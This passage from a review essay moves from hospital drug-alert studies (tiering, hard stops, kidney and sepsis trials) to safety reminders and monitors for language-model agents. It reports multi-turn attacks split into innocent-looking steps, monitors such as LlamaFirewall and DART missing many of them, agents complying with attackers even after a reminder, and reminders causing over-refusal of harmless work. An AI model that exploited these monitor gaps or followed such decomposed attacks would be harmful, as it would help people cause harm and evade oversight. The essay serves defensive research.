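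Brigham and Women's Hospital lost most of its alert tiering when it changed software in May 2015, which provides a test of tiering within a single institution. In the old outpatient system, a red box blocked the most dangerous drug combinations, a yellow box required the doctor to give a reason for continuing with moderate ones, and minor ones produced only a line of text at the top of the screen. In the new system, every interaction alert interrupted the doctor, none blocked an order, and only the colour, icon and label showed the severity.

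After the switch, interruptive interaction alerts rose from about 2 to about 11 per 100 orders, and the share that doctors accepted fell from 30.7% to 6.2%. Doctors therefore accepted about the same number of alerts per 100 orders, roughly 0.6 before the switch and 0.7 after it, while being interrupted far more often.

The new system also warned about many less important interactions, and doctors could reasonably override those warnings. But acceptance fell even for the same drug pairs in both systems. For citalopram, an antidepressant, with omeprazole, a stomach medicine, it dropped from 29.6% to 8.9%. The old system had blocked every order for clarithromycin, an antibiotic, with simvastatin, a cholesterol drug. In the new system, doctors accepted only 11 of 61 alerts about that pair.

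The timing of the warnings changed along with the tiering. The old system showed a warning as soon as the doctor chose a drug. The new one showed all the warnings together when the doctor signed the orders, after most of the work was done, and let the doctor dismiss them with one click. Wright and colleagues conclude that such features of the workflow, including the weaker tiering, probably mattered most. Acceptance of moderate alerts had fallen by about 22 percentage points, and the later removal of minor alerts, which halved the number of interaction alerts, recovered only 2.3 of those points. This supports their conclusion, although doctors were still seeing almost three times as many interaction alerts as in the old system.

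A tiered system works only as well as its severity ratings, which vary between drug databases. In *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, researchers ran the same 130 prescriptions through several commercial databases. One rated 45% of the interactions it found as major, and another rated 5.5%. A hospital that made every "major" interaction a hard stop would block far more orders with the first database than with the second.

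### Notices that do not interrupt

A passive notice appears on the screen but does not require a response. Samsung Medical Center in Seoul began using passive notices for all its medication alerts in 2016. A coloured message appears beneath the order while the doctor is typing it, and disappears if the doctor revises the order as recommended. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) analysed 2.7 million of these alerts, shown to 993 doctors over 18 months, and found that the doctors overrode 61.9% of them. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports that doctors in the hospital's emergency department overrode 63.8% of 102,887 alerts.

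These rates are low compared with those for most pop-ups, but neither study had a control group, so we don't know how the same doctors would have responded to pop-ups with the same content. In both studies, more than half of the alerts were about doses, unlike in systems that mainly warn about interactions or allergies.

The researchers' method of counting overrides may also make the system look better than it is. Doctors did not have to respond to alerts, so the researchers inferred an override when the relevant part of the order stayed the same. Yoo and colleagues had two clinicians check a sample, and the inference was correct 95% of the time. But the software checks each part of an order as the doctor enters it, and the records don't include the reason for a change. A doctor who corrects a typing mistake, or who would have changed the dose anyway, may therefore count as having accepted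 an alert.

Passive notices did not prevent doctors from overriding a larger share of alerts over time. The override rate began to rise after about a year, and each doctor's rate was on average 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. Doctors who received more alerts had larger increases. Desensitisation could explain the trend, but the number of alerts was also rising, and Cha and colleagues did not assess whether the overrides were appropriate.

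In the review of 69 studies, all four before-and-after or time-series studies of passive alerts reported better prescribing, but none of the randomised trials tested a passive alert. The evidence suggests that an alert can change prescribing without interrupting anyone, but it doesn't show whether a passive alert does so as often as a pop-up.

### Hard stops

Hard stops change behaviour far more than ordinary alerts do. A randomised trial led by Strom in Philadelphia shows both how effective they can be and what can go wrong. It tested an alert for patients prescribed both warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that slows the body's removal of warfarin and so raises the risk of bleeding. The researchers assigned 1,981 clinicians to either standard practice or a nearly hard stop that appeared when they ordered one drug for a patient on the other.

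Clinicians responded as desired, by not reordering the drug within ten minutes, after 111 of 194 alerts in the hard-stop group (57.2%) and 20 of 148 in the control group (13.5%). However, four patients in the hard-stop group received necessary treatment late, two of them the antibiotic and two warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports delays of up to three days. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reports that its review board ended the trial after six months and that none of the four came to harm.

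If clinicians in the hard-stop group had responded like the control group, they would have given the desired response about 26 times instead of 111. The hard stop therefore changed about 85 more orders, or roughly 21 for each delayed treatment. Whether this was worthwhile depends on how many of the 85 combinations would have caused serious bleeding, which the trial was too small and too short to show.

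Weaker alerts can also reduce dangerous combinations with warfarin, though by less. *Electronic medication alerts reduce inappropriate prescribing of warfarin with interacting drugs* reports a 15% reduction in orders for interacting drugs, from 3,294 to 2,804 per 10,000 warfarin patients, at a health care organisation whose doctors could override the warning or choose another drug. The study compared orders over time and covered other drugs as well, so we cannot tell from the two results how much extra benefit the hard stop brought.

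Hard stops may need to be rare to work. One study in a review summarised by TechTarget suggested that clinicians had accepted its hard stops because they seldom met one. The reviewers also recommended testing each hard stop with users and assessing possible harms before introducing it. These checks matter because, as the Philadelphia trial showed, a rule that is right for most patients can be wrong for a few who urgently need the drug, and the software then has to offer a quick way to proceed.

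### Whether patients did better

Alerts change prescribing much more easily than they improve patients' health, or at least the change in prescribing is much easier to demonstrate. In the review of 69 studies, 58 found that alerts improved prescribing. Only about ten reported on patients' health, and seven of those found a benefit. Studies with weaker designs also gave more favourable results. Prescribing improved in 50 of the 56 non-randomised studies but in only eight of the 13 randomised trials.

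The kidney-injury trial by Wilson and colleagues is among the most rigorous tests of an alert's effect on patients. Between March 2018 and December 2019, software at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island randomly assigned 6,030 adults with acute kidney injury to usual care with or without a pop-up. The pop-up showed the diagnosis and linked to a set of tests the clinician could order, but it did not recommend a treatment for the particular patient.

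Clinicians responded somewhat to the alert. They recorded the condition for 70.0% of patients in the alert group and 63.0% in the control group, and ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% and 34.8%, respectively. But the main outcome, which was worsening kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days, occurred in 21.3% of patients with the alert and 20.9% without it. The relative risk was 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13), so a relative reduction of more than 7% is unlikely. The researchers had considered 20% the smallest reduction that would justify another interruption.

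At the two non-teaching hospitals, which had 765 of the patients, 15.6% of the alert group died within 14 days, compared with 8.6% of the control group. Death rates at the four teaching hospitals were slightly lower with the alert, and across the whole trial 8.9% of each group died.

The difference in deaths at the non-teaching hospitals is worth taking seriously. Before the alert went live at those two sites, the researchers had already planned to compare hospitals. Adjusting for patients' characteristics reduced the relative risk of death from 1.82 to 1.58 but did not eliminate the difference. The control group's death rate also matched the hospitals' rate two years before the trial, so an unusually lucky control group is unlikely to explain the difference.

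However, the researchers grouped the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results, and a trial with many secondary comparisons is likely to produce some striking differences by chance. They also found no mechanism, since fluids, drugs, specialist consultations and the number of other alerts did not account for the deaths. Wilson and colleagues call the result "hypothesis generating", which seems right. It is a good reason not to assume that a purely informational warning is harmless, though it does not establish that the alert caused any deaths.

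Later research on kidney alerts is only slightly more encouraging. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no clear effect on deaths (relative risk 0.96, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.03). With alerts, patients were 9% less likely to progress to a worse stage of injury but 16% more likely to receive dialysis. The increase in dialysis could reflect either timely treatment or overtreatment.

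The reduction in progression was larger, at 15%, when the alert came with recommendations for care. The lack of recommendations could plausibly explain why the purely informational alert failed, but the evidence is thin. Of the five studies that measured progression, only the trial by Wilson and colleagues tested an alert without recommendations. Two of the other four were not randomised, and *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* notes that non-randomised studies of kidney alerts have tended to report better results than trials.

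In a newer trial, Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues tested more specific alerts, which warned clinicians when patients with kidney injury were taking drugs that could make it worse (*A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, 2023). MDedge reported that clinicians stopped these drugs more often, but patients' outcomes improved only in a subgroup (*EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression*, 2022).

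Alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, have done better. In a trial at five Saudi hospitals, 45 wards began using an automatic sepsis alert at randomly assigned times between 2019 and 2021. Patient Safety Learning's *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024) reports significantly fewer deaths in hospital within 90 days with the alert. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the alert went to the nurse and the physician, and the hospitals trained staff to respond and expected them to acknowledge it. The trial therefore tested the alert as one part of a programme of screening and response.

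A smaller randomised study, described in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, combined a sepsis warning with an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and the median days patients spent alive and out of hospital in the following four weeks rose from 22.5 to 24.1.

Non-randomised studies of sepsis alerts should be interpreted more cautiously. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used alerts, but death rates may have been falling anyway. In *Digital innovation in healthcare*, a study of English hospital groups, the odds of death were 5% to 12% lower after hospitals introduced sepsis screening. Once the researchers allowed for existing trends, the reduction was significant in only two of the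 three groups that had introduced screening.

The most likely reason for the difference between the two conditions is that doctors can treat sepsis quickly with antibiotics, whereas acute kidney injury has many causes and, as Wilson and colleagues point out, no proven general treatment. An alert can help only if the recipient can do something useful and would otherwise have done it late or not at all.

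### Design rules from the medical evidence

Some of the rules below have stronger evidence than others, and the reasons for them do not all apply equally to language models. Rules based on the limits of human attention need new tests on models.

| Rule | Basis | Relevance to language models |
|---|---|---|
| Limit alerts to risks that matter in the particular setting | Trial-based (Dutch intensive care), though some units had no alerts before | Likely to apply, since false alarms can also spoil a model's harmless replies |
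| Reserve hard stops for actions that are almost never right, and monitor for delays | Trial-based for the change in orders and the delays; expert opinion on when to use them | Likely to apply, since software can block a model's action and may block legitimate work |
| Measure the final outcome as well as the immediate response | Trial-based (kidney injury) | Applies directly |
| Recommend a specific, effective action | Observational, from comparisons between studies | Plausible but needs testing |
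| Remove alerts that recipients nearly always override correctly | Observational, with small gains in acceptance | Uncertain, because the main reason is limited human attention |
| Match the force of the interruption to the severity of the risk | Observational | Uncertain for wording, clearer for blocking actions |
| Show minor warnings passively | Observational, without control groups | Weak, because a reminder enters the model's context as text and has no pop-up to replace |
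| Silence a repeat once the recipient has answered, until the facts change | Expert opinion | Uncertain, because a model may need the rule again after a summary deletes it |

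## Choosing what triggers a reminder

A developer can send a reminder on every turn, once the conversation reaches a certain length or duration, or when a monitor flags a risk. The best choice depends mainly on how much harm a needless reminder does. A reminder to refuse needs an accurate trigger, which is hard to build because dangerous conversations are rare. A milder reminder may be harmless enough to send on every turn, but there is little evidence for this.

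### What each trigger can miss

An always-on reminder appears on every turn, whatever the content. It can't arrive late or miss a conversation, but the developer has to write it before knowing what the danger will be, so the text tends to be general. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) compared agents given a "trust" prompt with agents given a prompt containing a safety warning. The warning reduced successful attacks for most models, but the effect varied by model and type of risk. Most models improved little in the "robustness" category.

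A length or time trigger fires only once drift has become more likely. ChatGPT, for example, suggests taking a break during long sessions (OpenAI, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). This kind of trigger doesn't fire in short conversations, so it misses any harm that happens quickly. *Unsafer in Many Turns* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MT-AgentRisk, a benchmark built from 365 harmful tasks for agents, each split into several innocent-looking requests. The attacks average 3.2 turns and none is longer than seven, so a reminder that starts at turn ten would miss them all.

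Length is still a useful signal. When Li and colleagues stretched 70 of the attacks over more turns, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed more of them, even when the extra turns were unrelated tasks. But Salmani and Lewis found that most of the decline in safety had happened by the sixth reply, before many people would call a conversation long.

The third option is a gated reminder, which the software sends only when a monitor flags the conversation. The simplest monitor is a rule about an event the software can observe. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a programming agent, OpenDev, whose software runs eight event detectors after every step. The software inserts a short reminder just before the agent would otherwise make a mistake, such as declaring a task finished too early.

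*OPRD* (2026) also ties reminders for coding agents to events, such as a tool result that exposes a failure. If no candidate reminder passes its checks, the software sends none. Both systems deal with programming mistakes, but the same design could trigger a reminder when an agent is about to email someone outside the company. However, such rules cover only events the developer anticipated.

A monitor can also miss an attack because it looks at too little of the conversation. Li and colleagues tested LlamaFirewall, which checks prompts and actions for danger, on 100 of their multi-turn attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still completed 85% of them, down from 88% without the firewall.

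### Why most alarms are false

Even a good monitor is wrong most of the time if the risk is rare enough. Suppose that 1,000 of a million conversations are risky, and that a monitor catches 90% of these with a false-alarm rate of 1% per conversation. It flags 900 risky conversations and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Its positive predictive value is

$$\frac{900}{900 + 9{,}990} \approx 8.3\%.$$

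Lowering the false-alarm rate raises positive predictive value far more than catching the remaining attacks does. Even if a monitor caught all 1,000 risky conversations, only 9.1% of its alerts would be correct if its false-alarm rate stayed at 1%.

| False-alarm rate per conversation | Harmless conversations flagged | Risky conversations flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,900 | 900 | 0.9% |
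| 1% | 9,990 | 900 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 900 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 900 | 90% |

Some real risks are this rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages showed explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a monitor with the same 90% and 1% rates judged single messages, only about 4% of its flags would be correct. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company accepts some false alarms in order to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations.

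A positive predictive value of 8.3% is close to the one in eleven that reviewers found for drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients. So many false alarms would risk alert fatigue in a hospital, but that concern does not apply directly to language models, because a model normally starts a conversation with no memory of false alarms in other conversations. Repeated false alarms within one conversation do stay in its context. A low positive predictive value is therefore not enough reason to reject a trigger. In the example, the monitor sends about eleven needless reminders for each one that applies. That may be acceptable if a needless reminder has almost no effect on the reply, but unacceptable if it often causes a refusal.

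The burden also falls unevenly on users. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A developer who looks only at the average rate could miss that working chemists get reminders often. Larger classifiers generally did better on these questions, so part of the problem is that small classifiers don't understand the chemistry well enough.

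### Counting by turn or by conversation

The arithmetic gets worse if the monitor checks every turn. With a false-alarm rate of $f$ per turn, and if false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in a harmless conversation of $n$ turns is

$$1 - (1 - f)^n.$$

For a rate of 1% per turn and 50 turns, this is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%. If every conversation in the earlier example had 50 turns, the monitor would flag about 395,000 harmless ones. Even if it also caught all 1,000 risky ones, its positive predictive value would be about 0.25%. To keep the rate at 1% per conversation, the developer would need about 0.02% per turn.

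In practice, false alarms aren't independent. A toxicologist who sets off the monitor once will probably set it off again, while someone planning a holiday may never do so. Because of this clustering, fewer than 39% of harmless conversations would have a false alarm, but the affected conversations would have more of them.

A false-alarm rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its unit and the length of the conversations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) sensibly measures false alarms on short prompts separately from those on long samples of ordinary traffic, and counts missed multi-turn attacks as a separate category.

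### Checking suspicious cases twice

Using two monitors in sequence can keep the false-alarm rate low without using too much compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind at Anthropic that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In one version, a small classifier screens every exchange and sends about 10% of them to a larger classifier. The small one can be oversensitive because its flags lead only to a second check.

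The final version replaces the first classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal state that adds almost no computation. In a trial on real traffic, this version flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for Anthropic's earlier system. Some of those flags may have been correct, so the false-alarm rate was at most about 0.05%. At that upper limit, about 2.5% of harmless 50-turn conversations would still contain a false alarm, assuming turns are independent.

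The low rate didn't come from letting attacks through. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break the system and found no single method that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions. However, weapons of this kind are a narrow subject with fairly recognisable content. The result shows that a very low rate is possible for one well-defined danger, but it is weaker evidence that the same is possible for risks that depend on how a whole conversation develops.

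### DART: tracking the model's internal state

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, tried to detect this second kind of risk. Their system, DART, monitors the agent's hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers that the model computes as it processes text. DART reads the list at one layer of the model, first after the system prompt and then after each new segment of the conversation. A segment is a user message or tool result, together with whatever the agent wrote just before it. If $h_i$ is the state before segment $i$ and $h_{i+1}$ the state after it, the shift is

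$$\delta_i = h_{i+1} - h_i.$$

To learn which shifts signal danger, the researchers recorded 30 harmful and 30 harmless conversations for each model and benchmark. They subtracted the average harmless shift from the average harmful one, which gave a direction $u$ in the space of hidden states. Each segment's score, $r_i = \delta_i \cdot u$, measures how far it moved the model in that direction. DART then adds up the scores so far:

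$$A_t = \sum_{i \le t} r_i = (h_{t+1} - h_0) \cdot u.$$

Several small shifts can therefore trigger a flag together even if none of them would alone. The total depends only on where the model started and where it is now, as the right-hand side shows. The separate scores are used to identify the segment that contributed most.

Harmless conversations also shift the hidden state, and over many turns these shifts can mask an attack. To correct for this, Wang and colleagues removed from $u$ the average harmless shift and the main ways harmless shifts vary. The parts they removed mostly reflected how far the conversation had progressed, whether a segment came from the user or a tool, and which tool it was. On ASEval, a benchmark of otherwise ordinary agent sessions that contain hidden malicious instructions, the correction raised the share of attacks caught from 7–40% to 60–85%, depending on the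 model.

Wang and colleagues allowed a false-alarm rate of 10% per conversation, so they set the threshold at the score that 90% of harmless calibration conversations stayed below. Once the total passes the threshold, DART adds a reminder before the agent's next action, at most once per conversation. The reminder quotes the segment that contributed most to the total. Quoting it helped some models and hurt others. The quote is followed by an instruction not to carry out that step or the wider task, and to say that the model cannot help.

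The researchers tested DART on six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using 40 harmful and 40 harmless conversations per model on each benchmark. The table gives averages over the six models, except where it shows a range.

| | MT-AgentRisk | ASEval |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged | 100% | 60–85% |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 12% | 0% |
| Attack success without DART | 84% | 97% |
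| Attack success with DART | 25% | 52% |
| Harmless conversations without a refusal, before DART | 93% | 97% |
| Harmless conversations without a refusal, with DART | 85% | 97% |

Results varied widely around these averages. With DART in place, the attack success rate on MT-AgentRisk fell to zero for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-24B, but only to 50% for Qwen3-14B and 53% for Qwen3-32B. On ASEval it ranged from 35% to 68% across models. DART flagged every attack on MT-AgentRisk, so the remaining successes there came from models that received the reminder and still complied with the attacker, which a better trigger could not have prevented. On ASEval, DART missed about a quarter of the attacks, so at least half of the remaining successes must also have come after a reminder.

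The false-alarm budget did not reliably predict the actual rate. On MT-AgentRisk, DART flagged none of the harmless conversations for Qwen3-8B but 28% for Mistral-24B. The share of harmless conversations in which Mistral-24B did not refuse fell from 97.5% to 75%. The zero on ASEval is also uncertain, because with 40 harmless conversations per model, a true rate of up to about 7% could easily produce no false alarms. Setting the threshold for a 0.1% budget would take thousands of harmless conversations.

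A 12% false-positive rate would be a problem in ordinary traffic. If one conversation in a thousand were risky and DART caught them all, fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct, and each false flag would trigger an instruction to refuse. Such a system seems better suited to settings where attacks are much more common, or to use as the first of two checks.

Both outcome measures are crude. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful, and a harmless task as unaffected by the reminder, if the agent's final response is not a refusal. The reminder instructs the model to say it cannot help, and that reply counts as a failed attack under the first measure. The second measure would miss replies that are worse but not refusals.

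DART also detects some dangers much better than others. In a test on Qwen3-8B, a version of the monitor trained on hidden instructions flagged 98% of harmless instructions that came in the same wrapper as malicious ones. It had mostly learned to recognise that an instruction came from outside, so it could wrongly flag ordinary instructions when an agent reads a to-do list or setup guide.

DART was much weaker when the dangerous act was the agent's own decision. On a benchmark of such cases, Wang and colleagues measured how often the monitor ranked an unsafe case above a safe one. Capable models reached only 65–71%, compared with 50% for guessing. DART also needs access to the model's hidden states, so it is mainly an option for organisations that run the model themselves. It added only 0.14 to 0.56 seconds per step in the tests.

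### ToolShield: guidance that is always on

Li and colleagues designed ToolShield as a defence against the attacks in their benchmark. Before deployment, the agent reads the documentation of each new tool, invents ways to misuse it, and tries them in an isolated environment. It then writes short safety lessons from the results. One lesson is to refuse as soon as malicious content appears, without waiting for the request to run it. The lessons for all five tools in the benchmark take roughly 2,500 to 6,400 tokens and stay in the agent's context throughout. ToolShield is therefore more like permanent instructions than a message repeated each turn, but it also tests giving guidance without waiting for a sign of danger.

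In the original tests, ToolShield reduced attack success by about 30 percentage points on average across six models. Attack success fell most for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 72% to 22%, but only from 79% to 60% for Gemini 3 Flash. Wang and colleagues found a similar average reduction on their own set of six models, from 84% to 55% on MT-AgentRisk. DART reduced attack success further, to 25%, and did better than ToolShield on every model. ToolShield caused slightly fewer refusals, with none in 91% of harmless conversations, compared with 85% for DART.

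DART may have done better partly because, as Wang and colleagues suggest, it intervenes only when the conversation shifts towards danger and names the message responsible. But the comparison also favoured DART in two other ways. The researchers had fitted DART's direction to attacks from the same benchmark, whereas ToolShield's lessons came from the agents' own experiments. DART's reminder also directly orders the model to refuse at the critical moment, while ToolShield's lessons leave the model to recognise that moment. So the result does not show that gating itself is better than constant guidance.

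Constant guidance can also interfere very little with harmless tasks. With ToolShield, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused none of 170 harmless tasks and completed 94.1% of them, compared with 95.3% without it. With no refusals in 170 tasks, the true refusal rate is unlikely to be above about 2%. Li and colleagues also wrote ten harmless tasks that resembled what the lessons forbid, such as masking IP addresses in a file, and the agent completed all ten.

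A developer can combine the two approaches. On 100 attacks against Claude Sonnet 4.5, ToolShield reduced the success rate from 88% to 15%. A second copy of the model that checked every step against a safety policy reduced it to 16%, at nearly twice the running cost. Using both reduced it to 7%, evidently because each stopped some attacks that the other missed.

### A one-line reminder on every turn

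Wang and colleagues also tested whether their own kind of reminder needs a monitor. They took 32 harmless situations in which Qwen3-14B was about to use a tool and added a one-line defensive reminder to each. The model still made a tool call in all 32, and in 94% it chose the same function as it had without the reminder. They conclude that an always-on reminder is safe for harmless tasks and that using a monitor to trigger it is an optional refinement.

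This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' main experiment, where sending a reminder in only 12% of harmless conversations lowered non-refusal by 8 points. The most likely explanation is the wording, since the main reminder tells the model to abandon the task and say that it cannot help. They do not quote the one-line version, but it probably did not tell the model to refuse. In a related test on agents that had followed an attacker's instructions, they counted the one-line version as successful only if the agent dropped the attacker's action and continued with the user's task. It succeeded in 20–52% of cases, depending on the model, which would be hard to explain if it had told the agent to stop.

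The 32 cases are too few to show that the one-line reminder is harmless, because even though no tool calls were lost, the true rate of loss could be as high as about 9%. The test also covered only one model and one step at a time, whereas an always-on reminder would act at every step of a long task. It is reasonable to infer that a mild reminder does much less damage than an order to refuse, but not that it does almost none.

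### SafeRemind: choosing the moment

*How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (Kim, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares gated and always-on versions of the same strong reminder. The method, SafeRemind, is for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. SafeRemind inserts a safety question into this thinking as if the model had written it. The question begins "Wait, is this request potentially harmful?", lists 14 kinds of harmful content that the model must not help with, and ends with a warning that adding a disclaimer may not be enough.

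The trigger is the model's uncertainty about its next word. Before each token, the model assigns a probability $p_v$ to every token $v$ in its vocabulary. The entropy of these probabilities,

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v,$$

is low when the model is nearly sure what comes next. SafeRemind checks the entropy at the end of each paragraph of thinking and inserts the question the first time it falls below 0.5. The standard version does this at most once per answer.

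Kim and colleagues trigger reminders when the model is most confident, as indicated by low entropy. They chose this moment after studying how DeepSeek-R1 7B reasoned about 87 harmful requests. Paragraphs in which the model questioned whether a request was safe were much more common before safe answers than before unsafe ones. Entropy was also lower just before these paragraphs (1.30) than before other kinds (1.47 on average). They interpret low entropy as a sign that the model has committed to a line of thought and needs a prompt to reconsider. The difference in entropy is modest (p = 0.032), and a model can also be confident because the next sentence is obvious.

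SafeRemind's trigger therefore chooses when to give the reminder but does not detect danger, since a model can be just as confident when solving an equation. Even so, the method made all five models safer on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests. The share of answers that a safety classifier judged safe rose from 53% to 90% for DeepSeek-R1 7B and from 71% to 98% for the 32B version. Models that were already fairly safe gained less, with QwQ 32B rising from 93% to 99% and AM-Thinking-v1 from 88% to 91%.

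Kim and colleagues then compared this version with one that inserted the question into the thinking for every request, using DeepSeek-R1 7B.

| Safety question | Harmful requests answered safely | Harmless questions refused | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 53% | 4.4% | 88.4% |
| At a moment of low uncertainty | 90% | 19.2% | 86.2% |
| On every request | 100% | 31.6% | 79.6% |

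Unlike the one-line reminder, this text hurt performance when it was always on. Using uncertainty to decide when to show it recovered most of the loss in maths but lowered safety by 10 points, and the model still refused harmless requests more than four times as often as with no reminder. Raising the entropy threshold, which made the question appear more often, increased those refusals to 27.2% and improved safety only slightly.

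The refusal figures probably overstate how often ordinary users would be refused. The harmless questions come from XSTest, a benchmark of questions that sound dangerous, such as what kind of drug crack is. The researchers also detected refusals by searching for phrases on a list that includes "illegal", a word that could easily appear in a helpful answer about crack. The maths result is harder to dismiss, because the model solved fewer problems even though none of the three versions refused any.

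It is less clear why gating helped. The question may have appeared in fewer of the harmless answers, or it may do less damage once the reasoning is under way. Inserting the same question at random moments would help separate these explanations. The tests also used single requests, so they can't show how the trigger would behave over a long conversation.

The choice between these two versions still depends on how common harmful requests are. The always-on question protected against 10 more of every 100 harmful requests than the gated one, but it also refused 12.4 more of every 100 harmless ones. If one request in a thousand were harmful, the always-on version would add about 1,240 needless refusals for each extra harmful answer it prevented. That number should be much lower for ordinary questions than for XSTest's, but the always-on version would also slightly worsen many of the answers the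 model did give.

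## Choosing how often to repeat a reminder

There is no good evidence yet that language models respond less to a safety reminder after seeing many of them, but there is also little evidence against it, because studies of repetition have mostly measured whether a model keeps up a persona or pursues a goal rather than whether it does harm. In those studies, the message's content mattered more than how often the model received it.

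### Can a model have alert fatigue?

Clinicians remember false alarms from earlier patients, but a model normally retains nothing from earlier conversations because its weights do not change during a chat.

Reminders can still affect later conversations in two ways. Some products save notes between conversations, so the model could later read a note saying that a customer's privacy reminders never applied. Later training can also change the model's weights. *OPRD* does this deliberately, using reminders to train coding agents to behave as if someone had reminded them. Training could also accidentally teach a model to ignore reminders if it rewarded the model for carrying on past many irrelevant ones, though this is speculation.

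*Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) uses "fatigue" as an analogy for the decline in a model's output as it generates a long text. That decline could happen in a conversation without any reminders, but a model has alert fatigue only if earlier reminders cause it to respond less to later ones.

Repeated reminders could lose their effect within one conversation in three ways. Copies of the reminder could crowd the context and distract the model. Irrelevant copies could lead it to discount the next one. The model could also follow the example of its own earlier replies in which it went ahead despite a reminder.

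### Crowding

When a reminder is repeated, distraction is a more serious concern than context space, which is rarely a problem. If software added the 47 tokens of rules from Chen's compaction experiment on each of 50 turns, the copies would total 2,350 tokens, less than 1% of a 400,000-token window.

In *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive*, Lavrenko (2026) put up to three copies of one instruction into a single prompt. The instruction told seven models to work through medical questions under eight headings and not to choose an answer too early. The share of responses that passed all eight automatic checks was 90.2% with one copy and 93.2% with two or three, so most of the benefit came from the first copy. Extra copies also had a small side effect, raising the share of responses that committed to an answer too early from 1.5% with one copy to 2.3% with two and 3.1%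 with three. Accuracy hardly changed. The result shows saturation rather than fatigue, because overall compliance did not fall as copies were added.

Repetition did more damage in a long task. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small model, on 400 simple bookkeeping steps, each of which required it to update a running count and flag any code it had seen before. When the full rules were repeated before every step, the model made a mistake about repeated codes within 25 steps in all eight runs on one machine. Without the repetition, it made no such mistakes that early. The software removed each copy of the rules from the history after the step, so the copies can't have piled up. The extra text beside the current record was apparently enough to disrupt the model. Irrelevant text also caused errors.

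A different kind of reminder worked well when repeated at every step. Serval added irrelevant text to disrupt the model's running count, then stated the correct count just before each message. The model miscounted in none of 20 runs, compared with 15 of 20 without the reminder and 19 of 20 with neutral text of the same length. A single correction was less reliable. In the 15 runs where Serval could test one, the count never recovered in five and recovered but failed again in four.

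It seems reasonable to restate changing facts often and fixed rules less often. A reminder of a count is soon out of date because the count changes at every step, while a rule such as "share booking details only with the person who booked" stays the same. However, Serval did not test intermediate frequencies or safety rules.

### Discounting

Language models pick up patterns from the text in their context. If ten reminders in a row were irrelevant to the request, a model might treat the eleventh as boilerplate. This would most closely resemble desensitisation in clinicians. People also become used to repeated security warnings, and *Safety Nudges* (2026), which tested warnings for chatbot users, recommends limiting redundant ones.

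Nobody appears to have directly tested whether models discount reminders. A test would need many irrelevant reminders followed by one that matters. Wang and colleagues sent at most one reminder per conversation. *TRACE* (2026) includes a defence that wraps every user message in a reminder but does not vary the frequency, so it can't show whether fewer copies would have worked better.

### Precedent

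There is better evidence that models imitate their own earlier actions. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026), a model acted as a guard that had to release some items and withhold others. After it correctly released an item that resembled a restricted one, it was more likely to release the restricted one too. One such release raised violations in every model tested, and three more added little. The effect persisted when several ordinary items came in between.

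This could make even a correct override harmful later. Suppose the travel customer asks for the hotel on their own booking, and a poorly aimed trigger attaches the privacy reminder. The model rightly gives the hotel. When the customer next asks about Dana Price's hotel, the conversation already contains an example of the model sharing a hotel just after a privacy reminder. This is an inference, since the guard experiment did not involve repeated reminders. It is still a good reason to avoid false alarms that closely resemble the real risk.

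Marking each item's status wherever it appears may be a better remedy than restating the rule. It removed at least 87% of the precedent effect in every model, and it worked better where the researchers compared the two. For the travel assistant, this would mean labelling the search result "booked by another customer".

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found a similar tendency in small agents after a tool call had just failed. Compared with one failure, two identical failures made the agent about 28 times as likely to repeat the call, and three made it about 56 times as likely (converted from changes in log-probability). An instruction not to repeat failed calls had no detectable effect.

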